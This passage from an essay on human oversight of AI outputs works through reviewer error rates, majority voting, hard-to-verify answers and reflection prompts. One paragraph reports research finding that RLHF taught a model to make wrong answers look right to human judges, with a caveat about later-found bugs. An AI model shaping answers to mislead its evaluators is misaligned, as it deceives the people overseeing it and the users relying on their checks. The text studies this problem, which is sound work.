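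The office could add reviewers and reject any output that at least one of them rejects. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. The table compares three cases: the reviewers miss errors independently of one another, none of them can notice half of the errors, or they all miss exactly the same errors. In the second case, each reviewer catches 54% of the noticeable errors, which is still 27% of all errors.

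| Reviewers | Errors that pass: independent misses | Errors that pass: half unnoticeable | Errors that pass: identical misses | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 146 | 146 | 490 |
| 2 | 107 | 121 | 146 | 956 |
| 5 | 41 | 102 | 146 | 2,217 |

The last column assumes that reviewers' false alarms are independent. If their misses are also independent, a second reviewer catches 39 more errors but rejects 466 more correct outputs. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the second still rejects those 466 correct outputs but catches no more errors. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between, because they read the same fluent text and often lack the same knowledge. The double check in Article 14 is therefore most useful if the two people have different information or methods.

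Requiring a majority would work worse for catching errors. If each of three reviewers has a probability p of catching an error, and their misses are independent, the probability that at least two catch it is:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 0.27, this is about 0.18, so the majority would catch only 36 of the 200 errors and miss the other 164. Its rejections would be more trustworthy, because it would reject only 71 right outputs. A majority catches more errors than a single reviewer only if each person catches more than half of them. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in the cell images when 10% of the cells were cancerous. The majority verdict of seven people missed more of the cancerous cells than an individual did on average.

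### Answers that people cannot easily check

These calculations assume that someone can tell which outputs are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers developed most measures of reliance for tasks with clear answers, which people either accept or reject. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a relationship or a career may never find out whether it was good, and a researcher can't easily score it as right or wrong.

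Even when a question has a definite right answer, reflection can reveal only some errors. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot when they can move out, and it replies that they must give two months' notice, so if they write on 1 March they can leave on 1 April. A tenant who stops to think can see that this is only one month. If the chatbot says 1 May instead, the answer is consistent, but the contract may require three months' notice. The tenant has to read the contract to find out.

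A prompt such as "Does each step follow?" suits an error in reasoning, while "Where does your contract say this?" suits a false claim about a tenant's contract. The second prompt works only if the tenant then opens the contract. Prompts can also help people use what they already know, as when a tenant remembers that a neighbour had to give three months' notice.

Training could make AI errors harder to catch if it removes the ones people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Many companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but people mistook its wrong answers for right ones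 more often, by about 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programs.

That result now looks less secure, because researchers who later reviewed the code reported serious bugs in the training setup, and the effect did not appear when they corrected one of the experiments. But other evidence also supports the general concern. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so a company that rewards answers people confidently approve could end up rewarding length.

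### A useful layer or false reassurance?

Supporters of reflection prompts can argue that a safeguard doesn't have to catch every error to be useful. On this view, even the reviewer who misses 146 errors is valuable if the 54 they catch would have injured someone. A prompt takes little effort and may stop some seriously harmful errors. People sometimes have information that the AI lacks, such as a contract, a patient's history or their own experience, and a question can remind them to use it. Prompts can also work alongside safeguards that don't depend on the reader's judgment, such as automatic checks against a database or warnings tied to particular answers.

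Critics can reply that a weak safeguard may displace better ones. If a company counts the question "Have you checked this answer?" as its protection against errors, it has less reason to improve the AI or provide sources. A user who clicks "Yes" is then on record as having approved the answer, even if they had no way to check it. This is Green's worry about blame on a smaller scale, and it is strongest for errors the user could not have noticed.

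Suppose a prompt doubled the detection rate of the reviewer in the example to 54% without causing more false alarms, a better result than any prompt in these experiments has reliably achieved. Of the 200 errors, 92 would still pass. If the company instead halved the AI's error rate to 1%, and the reviewer still caught 27% of the errors, 73 would pass. The reviewer would read the same number of outputs in either case. Improving the AI also removes errors that no reader could have found, though the reviewer may become less alert as errors get rarer.

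Reflection prompts make most sense as an extra check where errors are visible in the answer or in documents the user has at hand. An organisation that wants to count a prompt as a safeguard can test it by planting known errors among real outputs, at a realistic rate, and comparing reviewers who see the prompt with reviewers who don't. It should record how many errors each group catches and how many correct outputs it rejects. Some errors should be detectable only by consulting another source, because a test with only obvious mistakes would make the prompt look more effective than it is.
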